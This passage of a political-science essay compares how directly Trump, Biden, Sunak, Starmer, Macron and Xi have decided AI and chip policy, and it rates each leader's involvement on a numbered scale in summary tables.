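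Conflict between departments mattered in the Megaspeed case, where the dispute between Commerce and the other departments went to the Oval Office. It does not explain the government's share of Nvidia's revenue, which Trump negotiated with Jensen Huang, or the renaming of artificial intelligence, over which no department is known to have quarrelled. It also does not explain why the question of Blackwell chips reached Trump, since his advisers almost all agreed.

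### Intel, US Steel and a rare earth mine

Trump intervenes in other industries in much the same way. The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026) compares his effort to restore Huang as Nvidia's chief executive to several earlier deals.

| Company | What the government obtained | Trump's reported part | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel | The right to name a director, and the last word on idling plants, cutting production and moving jobs abroad | Campaigned against its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, then accepted the sale on these terms | 3–4, provisional |
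| Intel | A 10 per cent stake, making the government its largest shareholder | Called for the chief executive to resign shortly before the deal | 3–4, provisional |
| MP Materials, a rare earth miner | A stake that made the Pentagon its largest shareholder | Not described | Unknown |

Intel makes chips, and China's hold on rare earths was a main subject of the trade talks, so neither deal is entirely separate from AI or rivalry with China. US Steel is the clearest comparison because it makes an old product and its buyer came from an allied country. Even so, Trump threatened to block the sale and then allowed it in return for a concession, as in the H20 agreement with Nvidia.

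But Biden also decided the US Steel case himself. An interagency committee reviewed the sale on security grounds and failed to agree, and he blocked it in January 2025. The law gives the president that power, so the case would have reached whoever held the office. Trump differs in the bargain he made rather than in his involvement. His terms may also bring him more such decisions, because a proposal to idle a steel plant can now go to the White House instead of being settled by the company's board.

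Trump's habits could explain why he took part in some technical matters and ignored others. He was most involved where there was a person to bargain with or telephone, such as Huang or David Sacks. But the matters without such a person, like the design of cyber tests, were also the most technical, so complexity predicts nearly the same pattern. The press also reports on the companies he confronts and not the thousands he leaves alone, so we can't tell from a few striking deals how often he intervenes.

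### Britain and the European Union

Trump's habits don't fully explain why AI decisions rose to leaders, because the same thing happened in Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He invited China although his predecessor Liz Truss publicly urged him not to, and defended the choice in a speech. That puts him at least at step 3 on who attended, and probably at step 4 on the decision to hold the summit.

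A leader can host a summit without deciding any rules. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI carried serious risks, but the declaration set no threshold and required nothing of companies. In the same weeks, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test models and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He decided to create the institute but left specialists to decide what to test and how.

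Keir Starmer changed the emphasis after he took office in July 2024. In January 2025 he launched a plan for using AI to promote economic growth. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford had written its fifty recommendations at the government's request, and the government said it would take all of them forward. Starmer therefore seems to have approved the recommendations more than chosen them, though he may have shaped them earlier. His government had also promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it introduced no bill in 2025. It is not publicly known whether Starmer decided to wait or made no decision.

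The institute survived the change of prime minister. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, four months before Howard Lutnick renamed its American counterpart. Both institutes continued testing under their new names. No known account describes a British prime minister choosing a test or judging a model.

The European Union has taken more of the decisions out of leaders' hands. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. The European Commission can adjust the threshold, and its AI Office supervises the developers. Emmanuel Macron cannot lawfully exempt a French company from the Act.

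National leaders did take part while the AI Act was still being negotiated. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules on the models underlying most AI products, and Macron publicly criticized the compromise that negotiators reached in December. European leaders therefore seem to have helped decide whether to have a rule and left officials to apply it. Legal procedure explains much of this pattern. Trump could cancel Biden's order on his first day, but changing the AI Act requires a proposal from the Commission and agreement from the Council and the European Parliament.

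Australia is a much weaker case. Its prime minister disclosed a breach of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The announcement shows that the prime minister had been told about the breach, which is step 1, but not who chose the response. Medical records are also sensitive enough that a prime minister would announce a breach whatever its cause.

### China and the summits

On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. A professor lectured, and Xi called for technological self-reliance and better early-warning systems for AI's risks. The session shows that Xi was paying attention to AI and wanted officials to know it. Whether he chose between policy options is unclear, because the party publishes a summary of what he said but not the papers he read.

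China's ministries write most of the detailed rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies jointly issued the country's main regulation on generative AI in July 2023. But delegation is harder to recognize in China because the Cyberspace Administration also serves a party commission that Xi chairs. Outsiders cannot tell from a regulation whether officials brought him a draft or wrote what they expected him to want.

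The Politburo held an earlier study session on AI in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT made the subject famous, so recent public alarm can't explain that session. Rivalry with the United States can explain it, and so can AI's novelty, since the Politburo regularly studies new technologies, including blockchain in 2019.

Leaders also discussed AI at summits before Trump returned to office. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two leaders affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither president needed technical advice to understand this statement of principle.

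Before Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing shared risks, Financial Express reports. The day after the meeting, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. The two leaders gave officials permission to talk, but they are not known to have settled what counts as an incident, which matters more to anyone using the channel.

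| Choice | Leader's known part | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2023 summit | Sunak announced it and defended China's invitation | 3–4 |
| Britain's 2025 AI plan | Starmer launched recommendations by an adviser | 2, provisional |
| Tests at the AI Security Institute | None known | 0–1 |
| Europe's rules for general-purpose models, 2023 | Macron argued for lighter ones | 3–4 on France's position, provisional |
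| Applying the AI Act | None known, and the law gives the task to the Commission | 0–1 |
| China's AI strategy, April 2025 | Xi presided and gave instructions | At least 1, probably higher |
| China's 2023 regulation | Not visible from outside | Unknown |
| The 2026 American–Chinese dialogue | Trump's and Xi's governments announced it around their summit | At least 2, provisional |
| Australia's disclosure of the Medicare breach | The prime minister announced it | At least 1 |

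Leaders in these governments appear at the higher steps for summits, national strategies and whether to regulate, and at the lower steps for testing and applying rules. The American record on model testing is similar. Trump's decisions on chips are the exception, because he decided which product China could buy and, in part, at what price.

### Which explanations survive

Public salience remains a plausible explanation for decisions about data centres, but it does not explain most of what Trump decided himself. Media attention is a better explanation, since the accord and the Super Intelligence Force followed weeks of alarming coverage, and Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed only after the press took up the case. But nobody has counted the stories that preceded each AI decision, so this judgement rests on a few well-known episodes, which are also the ones reporters were most likely to investigate.

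Conflict between departments remains an explanation for particular cases, especially Megaspeed. Novelty helps explain why White House staff took up model testing, but not why decisions moved from an established chip licensing system to the president.

The broad claim that rivalry between states pushes AI decisions up to leaders is difficult to disprove. Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, but one can make that argument about almost any AI policy, from state laws to power stations, so it doesn't help predict which decisions will reach him. The narrower prediction about summits is more useful, and it fits the chip decisions fairly well. Trump considered Blackwell sales before meeting Xi in October 2025 and approved the H200 within about six weeks of that meeting. The prediction doesn't fit the cancelled signing in May, which followed Sacks's telephone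 call and needed no decision from China.

Biden's record is the best available way to separate the effects of rivalry with China from those of Trump's personal style. Biden faced the same rivalry and twice discussed AI with Xi, but he is not known to have bargained with a chief executive over the price of an export licence. Rivalry therefore seems enough to put AI on a summit agenda under either president. The bargaining seems to come from Trump's own style, particularly since he did much the same with US Steel.

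That comparison covers only two presidents, and other things changed between them. Nvidia was worth far more in 2025 than in 2022, China had learned to use its magnets as a bargaining tool, and AI models had become much more capable. Biden's papers on chips are also mostly closed, so he may have been more involved than he appears. Adding Sunak, Starmer, Macron and Xi does not help much, because their countries' constitutions and companies differ as well as their temperaments, and so does the quality of the evidence. For the chip decisions of 2025 and 2026, Trump's habits and the rivalry with China nearly always lead to the same prediction, so the cases so far can't show how much each contributed.
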